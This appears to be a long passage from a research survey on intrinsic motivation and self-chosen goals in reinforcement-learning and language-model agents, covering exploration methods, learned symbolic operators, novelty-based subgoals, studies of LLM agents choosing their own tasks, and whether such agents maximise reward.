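| Agent | Task rewards during data collection | Average score on 20 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dreamer | Yes | 695 |
| Plan2Explore | No | 564 |
| Curiosity (prediction error) | No | 489 |
| Random actions | No | 342 |

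They describe the result as almost matching Dreamer, but on average it is closer to four fifths of Dreamer's score, with large differences between tasks. Plan2Explore did better than Dreamer at making a one-legged robot hop (433 against 337) but much worse at making a four-legged one walk (183 against 921). On four of the 20 tasks, data from random actions led to better results than Plan2Explore's own data.

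The most persuasive experiment tested transfer. A Dreamer agent whose data came only from running forwards did about as badly as random exploration when asked to run backwards or do flips, while Plan2Explore did well at all of these tasks. Planning further ahead also helped. On eight tasks, after a million steps without reward and 150,000 with the task reward, the full agent averaged 644, compared with 259 for a version that could plan for disagreement only one step beyond its stored experience.

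### A world model made of objects

*Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022) adapts this approach to robots that handle objects. Blaes and Martius also worked on *Control What You Can*. The new system, CEE-US, keeps disagreement as the reward but uses a world model that represents each object separately. One learned function predicts how any two objects affect each other, and another combines these effects to predict how each object moves. What the model learns from one cube therefore applies to other cubes.

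CEE-US plans as it acts. It simulates many sequences of motor commands in its world model, adds up the disagreement along each, and improves the most promising ones. It carries out only the first command and then plans again. After 20 rollouts of 100 steps, it retrains the model on the new data. When free play ends, the user's reward function replaces disagreement in the planner, and the model needs no more training.

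In one test, a ball-shaped agent slides around a playground with a light cube, a heavy cube, a pyramid and a cylinder. After 25 rounds of training, the object-based model was already uncertain mainly around the objects, which drew the agent towards them. A standard neural network needed more than 100 rounds to produce useful estimates. Agents that used curiosity to train a policy instead of planning spent most of their time in empty space or along the walls.

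In the second test, a robot arm given several blocks began lifting them after 30 rounds, or 60,000 steps. Sancaktar and colleagues report that the trained model later let the planner stack, flip and throw objects, and handle numbers of objects it had not encountered before.

This agent has no goals while it plays and keeps no record of success, so its motivation is knowledge-based. The comparison with *Control What You Can* is also limited because the ball can push every object in the playground directly, without fetching a tool first. A planner with a short horizon might never discover an effect that takes hundreds of steps to produce.

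The designer has to tell CEE-US which numbers describe which object, much as Blaes and colleagues supply goal spaces. Plan2Explore works from images and doesn't need this information. With both methods, the user must be able to write the later task as a reward function.

SENSEI, from the same group in 2025, addresses the further problem that an uncertain outcome may be of no practical interest. A model trained on images and text compares pairs of images and picks the more interesting one. The agent learns to predict these choices and seeks situations that are interesting as well as uncertain. This extends the approach of Plan2Explore, but it imports human ideas about what is worth doing.

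In the 2026 comparison by Keller and colleagues, the best reward in Craftax was a measure of novelty, which is further evidence for supplementing or replacing disagreement as a reward.

### Turning practised skills into symbols

An agent can also learn its skills before it has any facts to plan with. Oddi, Rasconi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience*, begin with a robot system called M-GRAIL. It notices events that it can cause, stores them as goals, and practises them where its competence is improving. Once a skill has become fully reliable, a second procedure turns it into an operator:

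1. It compares the states in which the skill worked with those in which it failed, and learns a test for when the skill can start.
2. It compares the states before and after the skill to find out which variables the skill changes and what values they end up with.
3. It turns each such outcome into a symbol, a named test that is true in some states and false in others.
4. It writes the operator by listing the symbols that must hold beforehand and those that the skill makes true or false.

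The example is a row of six light bulbs that a robot can touch. Bulb 1 always lights up when touched. Bulbs 2 to 5 light up only if the bulb before them is on, and bulb 6 lights up and turns off all the others. From the robot's experience with the bulbs, the procedure produced operators such as "touch bulb 3", with the precondition "bulb 2 is on" and the effect "bulb 3 is on".

Oddi and colleagues report cases where this goes wrong. In one variant, touching bulb 1 also turns on bulb 2, but the learned operator had the skill turning bulb 2 off. Bulb 1 alone was enough to recognise the outcome, so the learning algorithm ignored bulb 2. The procedure then assumed that the skill makes the existing symbol "bulb 2 is on" false. A tighter description of the outcomes corrected this mistake, but it added an unnecessary precondition in another variant.

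The correction didn't fix the case where bulb 1 lit up only if bulb 2 was off and no skill could turn a bulb off. Neither version could represent this precondition. Symbols come only from the results of skills, so the system had no symbol for "off", and more practice with the same skills wouldn't have helped.

*Option Discovery for Autonomous Generation of Symbolic Knowledge* (Sartor, Oddi and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to the Treasure Game, a maze with ladders, levers, a key and a locked door. The agent starts with five simple actions: up, down, left, right and interact. It repeats one until another becomes possible, for example walking left until it can climb. The agent treats this change as a surprise and stores the behaviour as an option. It found 11 options, from which the procedure built 1,528 operators. A standard planner then produced a 33-step plan for bringing the treasure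 home. The whole process took 30 minutes on a desktop processor.

That system discovered its options and built its symbols only once. *Synthesizing Evolving Symbolic Representations for Autonomous Systems* (Sartor, Oddi and colleagues, 2024) repeats the process in a loop. In each cycle, the agent looks for new options, explores with them, rebuilds its operators, and uses the planner to reach the place where it will explore next. The later system therefore uses motivation both to collect skills and to set goals for the planner.

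They compared three ways of choosing where to explore, in five mazes. The agent succeeded if the operators it had learned produced a correct plan for the whole game. The table gives approximate success rates over ten trials, towards the end of 15 cycles. For the largest maze, the figures for random actions and random goals are upper limits.

| Where the agent explores | Two mazes of moderate difficulty | Largest maze |
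| --- | --- | --- |
| Wherever random actions lead | 60–70% | 10% |
| From a random state it has visited | 90–100% | 20% |
| From one of the states farthest from the start | 80% | 90% |

Planning towards the frontier made a big difference in the largest maze, where the shortest solution takes 31 steps. This approach may suit the game unusually well, because the agent starts at the top and the treasure lies at the bottom. Distance from the start would be a bad way to choose where to explore in a world where the useful discoveries were close by.

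The designer provides less than GLIB needs: no facts, goals or ready-made skills. But the agent receives accurate readings for its own position and every lever, key and bolt. It can also tell at each moment which movements are possible, and it depends on this information to discover options.

### An operator for moving the heavy object

The agent of Blaes and colleagues learns skills for driving, carrying the tool and moving the heavy object, but it never writes down operators. If it did, a symbolic planner could work with the following three:

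| Operator | Precondition | Facts made true | Facts made false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive to tool | None | Agent is at the tool | None |
| Carry tool to heavy object | Agent is at the tool | Tool is at the heavy object | Tool is at its starting place |
| Move heavy object | Agent is at the tool; tool is at the heavy object | Heavy object is at the target | Heavy object is at its starting place |

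Given the goal "heavy object is at the target", the planner finds that only "move heavy object" achieves it. Neither of that action's preconditions holds at the start, but "carry tool to heavy object" satisfies one and "drive to tool" satisfies the other. The plan is therefore to drive to the tool, carry it to the heavy object, and move the object to the target. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the whole plan succeeds about 94% of the time.

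The subgoal networks already contain much of the information needed for the preconditions. With the example weights given earlier, counting the fact "agent is at the tool" as true whenever the network's score is at least 0.37 is the same as requiring the agent to be within one unit of the tool.

Oddi and colleagues' method would have more trouble with the arena. It describes symbols by ranges of single variables, such as "x is between 14 and 16". Since the objects start in different places in every rollout, no fixed range can express "the tool is at the heavy object". A designer could solve this by giving the agent the distances between objects as extra variables.

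Operators would remove two limits of the task graph. A planner could use the same operator several times in one plan, and it could choose tools according to the goal, with one operator for a tool that moves the object left and another for a tool that moves it right.

### Costs, errors and users' goals

Planning takes the least computation when each step of the plan accomplishes a lot. The 33-step plan in the Treasure Game, for example, replaces a much longer series of movements of two to four pixels each. The heavy computation is in building the operators, which the 2024 system does from scratch in every cycle, using all its data. GLIB took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per step of exploration, including planning, when its goals were general, but it couldn't run in Keys and Doors with specific goals because there were too many facts to consider. CEE-US doesn't build operators, but it must search through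 motor commands again at every step. Plan2Explore does its heavy computation during training and can then act quickly.

Errors in the model are often useful during exploration. A wrong rule gives GLIB a failed plan to learn from, and disagreement among predictors leads Plan2Explore and CEE-US to places where their models need data. But each method can miss some errors. GLIB doesn't plan for goals that its rules wrongly exclude, and the disagreement methods don't direct the agent to places where all their predictors make the same mistake. When the symbols are learned, a necessary one may also be missing, as with the bulb that had to be off.

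The same errors do more harm once a user sets the task, because the user needs the plan to succeed, whereas a failed plan during exploration still provides data. In some trials of the Treasure Game, an imprecise symbol made the system treat the agent as being at the foot of the starting ladder when it was at the top. The planner left out the first climb down, and the plan failed although nearly all of its other steps were correct. CEE-US is less prone to this kind of mistake because it observes the result of each command before planning the next.

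All these agents can later pursue a user's goal, but they take it in different forms. GLIB takes a goal as a combination of the facts that the designer chose, and its rules also apply to new objects. Plan2Explore and CEE-US take any reward function the user can write, such as minus the squared distance between the heavy object and a point on the floor. The Treasure Game system takes a goal in its own symbols, which have names like "symbol_22", so Sartor and colleagues renamed the operators by hand to make their 2022 plan readable. The arena agent can take a target position directly because it practised with such targets, but only for one object at a time.

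## Where the candidate goals come from

An agent can choose only among goals it can represent. Blaes and colleagues' agent could choose to practise with the tool because its designers had specified which coordinates belong together. A robot with a camera instead receives hundreds of thousands of pixel values, almost none of which is worth controlling on its own. To set itself the goal of moving a cup to a shelf, the robot first needs a variable for the cup's position.

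### Variables an agent can change separately

Thomas, Pondard and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Factors*, proposed that an agent could find such variables by acting and observing what changes. A network compresses each image into a short list of features, f₁, f₂ and so on, and the agent learns a separate policy for each one. Training looks for features and policies with high selectivity:

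sel(s, a, k) = E[ |fₖ(s′) − fₖ(s)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(s′) − fⱼ(s)| ]

Here s is the state before action a, and s′ is the state after it. Selectivity is the share of the total change that occurs in feature k, so it equals 1 when the action changes only that feature. The network must also be able to reconstruct the image from its features, which prevents it from leaving out most of the scene.

Suppose the agent on the simplified grid moves one square east. If the features are its x- and y-coordinates, only x changes, so x has a selectivity of 1. If the features are x + y and x − y, both change by one, so each has a selectivity of 1/2. The two pairs contain the same information, but x and y score higher because the agent can change them one at a time. In simple simulated worlds, training of this kind separated the controllable aspects of the scene without any extrinsic reward.

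Tools are a problem for this objective. When the agent carries the tool and the heavy object one square east, three x-coordinates change together, so the heavy object's position has a selectivity of only 1/3. The random object would also lower the score of the feature the agent meant to move, because each of its jumps adds to the total change.

*From pixels to factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) presents a method that finds the variables an agent can control by comparing the effects of its actions. It assumes that each action usually affects only a few variables, while the rest change as they would have anyway. A network learns to distinguish the effects of different actions, and the variables it needs for this are the ones the agent can influence. The method recovered the true controllable variables from images alone in three benchmarks with known structure: Taxi, FourRooms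 and a MiniGrid game with a key and a door. It did better than other methods of separating the factors in an image, but all three benchmarks are small grid worlds.

Even a perfect set of features leaves the agent with too many possible goals. With 20 features, it could try to set the values of more than a million different combinations, most of them pointless.

### Subgoals from moments of novelty

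Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, let the agent's own discoveries narrow the choice. They criticise earlier methods in which an agent that finds an interesting state sets itself the goal of recreating the whole state. A robot that once grasped a cup on a cluttered table would then try to grasp it with every other object in the same place, and it would need a new skill whenever someone moved a plate. Their agent keeps only the part of the scene that made the moment interesting:

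1. The agent picks an option it has already learned, favouring those that lead to places worth exploring, and uses it to reach that option's subgoal.
2. From there it follows a policy that seeks novelty. A network estimates novelty as roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to similar states, so four visits give 0.5 and a hundred give 0.1.
3. If the most novel state on this trip exceeds the running average by more than one standard deviation, the agent compares it with one or more dull states from the same trip.
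4. An off-the-shelf vision program divides the novel image into candidate features, such as the player, a key or a door.
5. The agent works out which features account for the difference in novelty and discards the rest.
6. It stores the remaining patches of the image as a subgoal. A classifier reports success whenever those patches match, whatever the rest of the screen looks like.
7. It trains a new option to reach the subgoal, with a reward of 1 on arrival.

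The simpler way to do step 5 is substitution. Suppose the agent has just picked up a key, and the estimated novelty is 0.50 (all numbers here are illustrative). If the agent edits the image so that the key is back on the floor, the estimate falls to 0.12. If it puts the player back where it was in the dull state, the estimate falls only to 0.46. If the estimate must fall by at least 0.1 for a change to count, the key stays in the subgoal and the player's position is left out.

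Substitution fails when either of two features alone would make a scene novel. Resetting just one of them leaves the novelty high, so the agent would discard both. When features interact in more complicated ways, Bagaria and colleagues approximate the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. If either feature is sufficient, whichever is added first gets all the credit, so each gets half on average and the agent discards neither.

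The experiments used five random seeds in each of three games with image observations and rare rewards. In MiniGrid-KeyCorridor, the agent searches rooms for a key and unlocks a door. In VisualTaxi, it collects a passenger on a 10 × 10 grid and delivers them to one of eight destinations. Both games give a reward only for completing the whole task. The third, Montezuma's Revenge, is an Atari game long used to test exploration.

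The experiments compared the new agent with three baselines. R2D2 explores by occasionally taking random actions, and CFN adds a reward for novelty, but neither learns options. Pixel Equality uses the same procedure as the new agent, except that a subgoal counts as reached only when the whole image matches. The new agent had the best final score in all three games. Pixel Equality beat CFN in KeyCorridor but did worse in the other two.

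Another experiment in Montezuma's Revenge gave the new agent and Pixel Equality the same fixed set of novel states, so that differences in what each discovered could not affect the result. Over four seeds, Pixel Equality scored 0 and the new agent scored about 1,100. This is good evidence that ignoring irrelevant detail makes subgoals easier to reach. But Pixel Equality is an extreme version of the older approach, because two images must be almost identical to match, and a moving enemy is enough to prevent a match. The experiments don't include the looser similarity tests that other researchers have used.

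In Montezuma's Revenge, the median classifier fired on 71.4 different states. One fired whenever the player appeared in a certain part of the screen, in any room. Others were oddly narrow, such as one that fired when the player picked up a key with exactly one life left. The number of options levelled off at around 200.

A classifier that fires on many states may still describe something the agent cannot control. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that some of their subgoals have this problem, such as those involving moving enemies. In the arena, the same method could easily produce the subgoal "random object in the north-west corner", because an event can be novel whether or not the agent caused it. Estimating how reachable each subgoal is may not exclude these cases, since an enemy on patrol will often reach the target location by itself and make the subgoal look reachable. Bagaria and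 colleagues suggest filtering subgoals with an estimate of controllability, and the formal measures of control would be natural candidates for that estimate.

The vision programs also supply prior knowledge, because they favour whole objects as features. The agent finds its own subgoals, but it ultimately uses them to earn a score that someone else defined, since its exploration policy is rewarded for game points as well as novelty.

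### Tasks written by a language model

All the goals so far describe a state, such as a value for some coordinates or a patch of image. A sentence can express much more. One agent in a study described below put eight cubes around a structure it had built, then set itself the challenge of going round the ring by hopping from cube to cube without touching the ground. This goal restricts the whole route, so no target position could express it. An agent can also easily recombine phrases such as "hop", "ring" and "without touching the ground" to form goals that nobody put on a list.

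A language model also has some information about what people find worthwhile. Most goals picked at random from those a sentence can describe would be possible but dull, such as putting a cube 3.7 units from another cube. Several research systems therefore ask a language model for interesting tasks, assuming it has learned from its training text what people find interesting.

A language model does not, however, come with a measure of the agent's competence. Its training text may show that juggling is harder than walking, but not whether this agent can juggle yet. MAGELLAN trains a predictor on the agent's own results to estimate competence, but most language-model agents have nothing comparable.

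Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, use automatic checks to make up for part of this. A single model, Llama-3.1-8B, plays two roles. As the challenger, it tries out the tools in an environment, such as a flight-booking database, and then writes a task in four parts:

- an instruction
- a program that checks whether an attempt has succeeded
- an example solution
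- three examples of failure

The system keeps the task only if the checking program accepts the solution and rejects all three failures. In the terms of Colas and colleagues, the instruction is the description z and the checking program is the achievement function R, so the model writes both parts of the goal. The same model, acting as the executor, then attempts the tasks and trains on its successful attempts.

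Zhou and colleagues generated 800 tasks and 12,000 rollouts, and tested the trained model on existing benchmark tasks it had not seen. The table gives the success rate per attempt, averaged over four trials.

| Environment | Before training | After training on its own tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation with tools | 20.3% | 31.8% |
| Web browsing | 16.2% | 44.9% |
| Retail customer service | 8.9% | 13.0% |
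| Airline customer service | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 23.5% |

An earlier method that also has the model propose its own tasks, but without checking programs, reached only 12.9%. This suggests that a model's own tasks are useful when something reliable filters out the broken ones. But more than 60% of the gain came from web browsing. When the much larger Llama-3.1-70B demonstrated how to do the tasks, the small model's average rose further, to 32.2%.

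The checks establish that a task is possible and that the listed failures don't count as success, but not that the task is a good one for the executor to practise now. The challenger stays fixed throughout, so it doesn't write harder tasks as the executor improves or drop the kinds that the executor has mastered. A selector based on learning progress could choose among the 800 tasks, but the system doesn't have one.

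### Agents left to choose their own activities

The challenger has instructions to write tasks of a particular form. Other researchers have given language-model agents more freedom, to see what they would do with it.

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave the small model Qwen3-4B file tools and a long-term memory, and told it to propose its own task whenever the user had none. It solved these tasks well but chose them poorly. Over repeated runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs for checking perfect numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these are common exercises in training data.

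Gaps in the agent's memory explain some of the repetition. It sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result without the task, and then proposed the same task in the next run. The tasks were most varied when the prompt encouraged it to store each task with its action and outcome. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent adjusted its next task, but it didn't save the advice and soon lost it. Nachkov and colleagues list choosing tasks of suitable difficulty among the abilities that current models lack. Their evidence consists of observations of one small model, without a numerical comparison.

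In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested larger models: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and each cycle began with the agent's notes from the previous cycle. The prompt told the agent, "You have no external task and can do what you want". The agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator, but could not run code or act on anything else.

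Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Pattern | Runs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Producing something over several cycles | 7 | Designing an algorithm based on ant trails and looking for bugs in it |
| Testing its own behaviour | 4 | Predicting its own first action in the next cycle, wrongly |
| Philosophical reflection on its own nature | 7 | Comparing its identity to a jazz improvisation |

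The pattern depended strongly on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Opus 4.1 were philosophical, while Grok 4 had one run of each kind. Szeider thinks the patterns most likely come from training on human text and does not claim that the agents are self-aware.

Some of the consistency may have a simpler cause in the models' low temperature, the setting that controls how random each word choice is. Szeider set it between 0 and 0.2, and at such low values, runs that start from the same prompt tend to begin in similar ways. The prompt also described the agent's cycles and memory at some length and gave it almost no other material to work with. The agent had no environment to act on, so it could hardly set itself a goal of controlling one.

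### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed agents on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a ring and a rock that creates more cubes on a hard enough impact. Their main experiment put thirteen agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of the island for thirty hours. Every hour, the island returned to its initial state and each agent lost everything except its own files, which included a diary and a list of techniques. The opening message was only "Begin", and an automatic message told the agent to continue whenever it stopped.

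The agents built towers, climbed to the highest peak, spelled their names in cubes, and set up basketball and bowling. One agent began each of 25 consecutive sessions by checking a list of the figures it had already drawn with cubes, then drew a new one. Another cancelled its record of 50 juggling cycles when it noticed that the cycles had been too quick for the cube to leave its hands. It tried again under stricter rules, having revised the achievement function as well as the goal.

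Cloos and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything by giving them four one-hour tasks and comparing them with thirteen new agents that had blank memory files.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest peak | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
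| Throw a block onto the peak from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The model's weights never changed, so any advantage had to come from the files. Cloos and colleagues confirmed this by editing the files. One agent had noted that throwing the rock makes new cubes. When they deleted every mention of this, the agent's average fell from six towers to two, but its scores on the other tasks hardly changed. Another agent had wrongly noted that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers removed the note.

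Six agents also discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump. The designers didn't know that their simulator allowed this. A language model could have read that a thrown object keeps the thrower's speed, but only an experiment could show that the technique worked on this island. Deleting it from one agent's files increased that agent's time to land a block on the peak from 60 seconds to 19 minutes.

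The island's interface gave these agents the name, position, size, orientation and colour of every object as text, so they didn't have to find variables in an image. This was at least as much help as the goal spaces in the arena provided.

Cloos and colleagues also ran agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. A language model rated the three Claude models' transcripts for signs of play and gave Opus about five times Haiku's score. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are among the newest models in any of these studies, but their developers have since released stronger models that none of the studies covers.

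### Choosing among six potions

On the island, nobody can say which goals would have been best to practise, and there are no human players to compare with. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller world, where a learner's goals can be compared with both the best choices and those of human players. The learner brews potions by choosing ingredients in the right order. Each of the six potions has a hidden recipe of two or four ingredients, and some recipes contain clues to others.

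After a short practice round, the learner has 144 trials and freely chooses a potion for each. A surprise test then covers all six potions. The 175 human participants, whose data came from an earlier study, received no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes. Each language model did the task 50 times in text form, with a full record of its earlier attempts in the prompt.

| Learner | Success in free trials | Success in the test | Chose the same potion as last time | Spread of choices (maximum 1.79) |
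| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

(Centaur is a model that its developers trained on data from psychology experiments to predict what people do. The spread is the entropy of the choices, here with natural logarithms, and reaches its maximum when the learner chooses all six potions equally often.)

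GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept brewing that potion. Its median test score was 17%, the score for knowing exactly one potion in six. Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive but usually kept trying a potion it had not managed to brew. People spread their attempts across potions, learned several recipes and often cycled through them.

Choosing goals by learning progress would correct GPT-5's habit, because learning progress falls to zero for a recipe that works every time. GPT-5 had the information needed to calculate it, since its prompt listed every previous attempt and its result, but it apparently used this record to find what worked rather than what it could still learn. In an earlier analysis of the same people's choices, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) concluded that a form of learning progress guides how people select goals.

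GPT-5 may have repeated recipes because of how it interpreted the game, rather than because it cannot practise broadly. The prompt described a game about creating potions, and repeating a recipe that works is a sensible way to create them. The prompt's record of earlier attempts labelled the free trials "Learning", but the prompt included no instruction to learn the recipes and no warning of a test. However, people interpret the same kind of instructions differently from GPT-5, and an agent that must be told to learn is not much use for choosing its own practice.

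Molinaro and colleagues tried several remedies. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step raised its test score to only 32% and made it repeat its previous goal even more often. Telling it to act as a student in a psychology study made almost no difference. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves or made-up words left most patterns unchanged, although Sonnet 4.5 succeeded much more often with the acrobatic moves, in 45% of free trials.

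GPT-5.4, the one newer model tested, used the same web page as the human participants. It tended to repeat its choices whether or not they had worked, and scored 18% in the test. Because both the interface and the model changed, this result doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-5 at choosing goals, but it gives no sign that a newer model solves the problem.

Results from a second game were similarly mixed. The player fills a net with one kind of sea animal at a time and loses the contents by switching to another. People tend to stick with a net longer than they should. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B had about the same bias as people, GPT-5 had a stronger one, and Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs. Imitating people would not be an advantage in this game, and Molinaro and colleagues don't treat human choices as the right answer in general.

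### What counts as self-generated

The goals of all these agents, often described as self-generated, can come from very different sources. A goal may come from a request in the prompt, from something common in the training text that the agent copied, or from a choice the agent made because of its own record of successes and failures. One way to separate these sources is to change one and see whether the goals change too.

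The prompt has a large effect. Nachkov and colleagues found that their agent explored its files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and that its tasks varied greatly with the wording. Szeider's prompt told agents that they were "designed for continuous exploration". On the island, Cloos and colleagues stress that they didn't ask for tasks, experiments or play. But a file that the agents had to read at the start of every session described them as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, and an agent that follows this description will look for something to do. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without the file and with a shorter prompt, but they tested what agents had learned only in those that had the file.

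GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 reacted very differently to the same prompt in Szeider's study, so those differences must come mostly from the models and how their developers trained them. The content of many goals also obviously comes from human text. Nobody on the island had mentioned bowling, constellations or a clock face, and an agent without human training data would be very unlikely to invent them from twelve cubes. The hopping challenge and the search for the highest throw are harder to trace to a particular example in human text, though both resemble things that players do in video games.

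Evidence that an agent's own record determines its goals is rarer. The agent that looked through its list of drawings before choosing a new one used its history to judge novelty, not competence. A better example is an agent that failed to reach the highest peak in its first hour. An hour later, it discovered that it could place the rock as a step, realized that the peak might now be within reach, and tried again successfully.

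Another agent never recorded the technique for jumping onto platforms, and spent most of its thirty hours laying out patterns on the ground. It may have chosen patterns because it couldn't climb, or it may just as easily have preferred patterns from the start and so had no reason to learn to climb. Researchers could settle this by deleting the jumping technique from the memory files of an agent that climbs often, leaving it without a task, and seeing whether it started making patterns. Cloos and colleagues used such deletions only to measure performance on tasks they assigned.

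The usual reply to complaints about borrowed goals is that human goals come from culture too. A child who wants to go bowling has seen or heard of bowling. Cloos and colleagues cite the historian Johan Huizinga, who observed that a game becomes a tradition when people repeat it. If a goal counted as one's own only when its content was original, very few human goals would qualify, and none of the arena agent's would, because all five of its goal spaces came from its designers.

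This reply is convincing about where the content of goals comes from, but it doesn't show that language-model agents select goals as people do. The potion game separates the two questions well because every learner had the same six goals, all invented by the experimenters. People differed a great deal in what they practised, while for most models, runs of the same model were mostly alike. People who share a culture can evidently still make very different choices among the same goals.

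Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception. It repeated goals and chose easy potions about as often as people did, and it learned nearly all the recipes without any reward for doing so. Its choices were still less varied than people's, and Molinaro and colleagues could not examine what produced them. A model that tracks its own progress and a model that has learned from human text to rotate among unfinished tasks could behave identically in a game with six potions. They would behave differently where the human habit works badly. If some potions had no recipe, for example, a model that tracked its progress would eventually stop trying to make them.

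## Do such agents still maximise reward?

An agent that practises wherever its success rate is changing doesn't seem to be after a score. But the change in its success rate is itself a number, and the agent favours tasks that yield more of it. A sceptic could argue that intrinsic motivation is therefore just reward maximisation with an unusual reward:

1. Training adjusts every component of the agent to raise some number.
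2. Anything that training adjusts in this way maximises reward.
3. So the agent maximises reward, and it differs from a planner with an extrinsic reward only in where the number comes from.

This argument reduces an apparent difference in kind to a detail of the design. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Agent-centric learning*, observing that intrinsic motivation only adds to or replaces the external reward, and that the agent still maximises a single number. They propose that agents should instead seek empowerment over their own stored knowledge, meaning the range of distinct, predictable ways they could rework it. However, they also give this quantity to the learner as a reward, so the sceptic could repeat the argument.

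*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) questions even the one difference that remains after the argument. It argues that all rewards in animals are internal, because food is rewarding only if the animal's own brain treats it as rewarding.

### What each component learns from

The agent of Blaes and colleagues makes a good test case, because its components learn separately.

| Component | What learning does | How far ahead it looks |
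| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-level policies | Reduce the squared distance to the goal | Later steps of the rollout |
| World model | Reduces the error in predicting the next state | One step |
| Subgoal networks | Reduce the error in predicting which states have the label 1 | Not at all (they fit past labels) |
| Task graph | Records how quickly each task succeeds after each other task | Not at all |
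| Task selector | Records the average progress and surprise from each task | One attempt |

The low-level policies fit the premise that training raises a number. The world model and the subgoal networks fit it only trivially, since their training reduces an error, as does fitting a straight line to data. The task graph and the selector only maintain running averages.

The selector picks tasks in proportion to their average values, whereas a maximiser would always pick the task with the highest value. If one task has a value of 0.05 and another 0.01, the selector picks the worse one a sixth of the time and earns about 0.043 per attempt instead of 0.05.

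The agent's rewards also conflict. As the world model improves, surprises become rarer and the selector's reward falls. When a policy succeeds every time, progress on its task drops to zero. If the whole system maximised the selector's reward, it would benefit from keeping a poor world model and never fully mastering any task. Blaes and colleagues describe the agent as motivated both to learn as fast as possible and to succeed as often as possible, but they don't say how to weigh one against the other.

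Maximising reward normally means maximising a total over the future, but the selector chooses tasks using only the reward expected from the next attempt. Suppose ten attempts remain. Task A raises competence by 0.02 each time. Task B does nothing for five attempts and then raises competence by 0.1 in each of the other five. Practising only B would yield 0.5 in total and practising only A would yield 0.2, but the selector soon neglects B because its first attempts yield no reward. If we call this maximisation with a discount factor of zero, we can still say that each component maximises its own reward, but "maximises reward" then covers agents that behave very differently from a planner.

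A reward's purpose can also differ from what it trains the agent to do. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rewards that define the task from rewards that serve as "bread crumbs" to help the agent learn it. Designers often mean an intrinsic reward only as guidance, not as something the agent should seek for its own sake.

Such agents do not always maximise extrinsic reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that intrinsic bonuses are known to change which behaviour is optimal. For example, an agent may keep watching a noisy television at the expense of extrinsic reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with a novelty bonus seek out danger, a behaviour known as "dancing with skulls".

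### The learner as part of the state

A reward function normally depends on the state of the world and the agent's action. Learning progress also depends on the agent's past attempts. The agent could carry the tool to the same target twice, with the same arrangement of objects and the same movements. Each time, it would earn 0.1 if its attempt ten rollouts of that task earlier had failed, and 0 if that attempt had succeeded.

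The obvious reply is to count the learner as part of the state. Fifty stored results are enough to calculate progress on the arena's five tasks. Calculating surprise also requires the world model and its record of errors. Predicting future progress requires the policies as well, because they affect whether the next attempt succeeds. If the state includes all of this, the selector's reward is a fixed function of the state.

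This reply is correct, but it makes the deflationary conclusion nearly trivial. If the state may include everything about the learner and its past, then for any deterministic agent, one can write a reward that it maximises, by giving 0 for the action the agent actually takes and −1 for every other action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses the same construction in a proof. A thermostat maximises reward in this sense, and so does an arena agent that ignores its progress and drives to the same corner forever, so the fact that two agents both maximise reward doesn't show that they are alike.

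### What rewards can express

The reward hypothesis, as Richard Sutton formulates it, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives, called the reward.

*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that reinforcement learning textbooks use "goal" both for maximising this total and for concrete accomplishments like grasping a spoon. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

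Abel and colleagues consider a designer, Alice, who wants an agent, Bob, to learn a task. Alice may use only a Markov reward, which depends on the current step and not on earlier history. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and Alice accepts any policy that takes a different action in each state. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both actions must be optimal in both states. Taking the same action in both states is then also optimal, so no Markov reward makes only the acceptable policies optimal.

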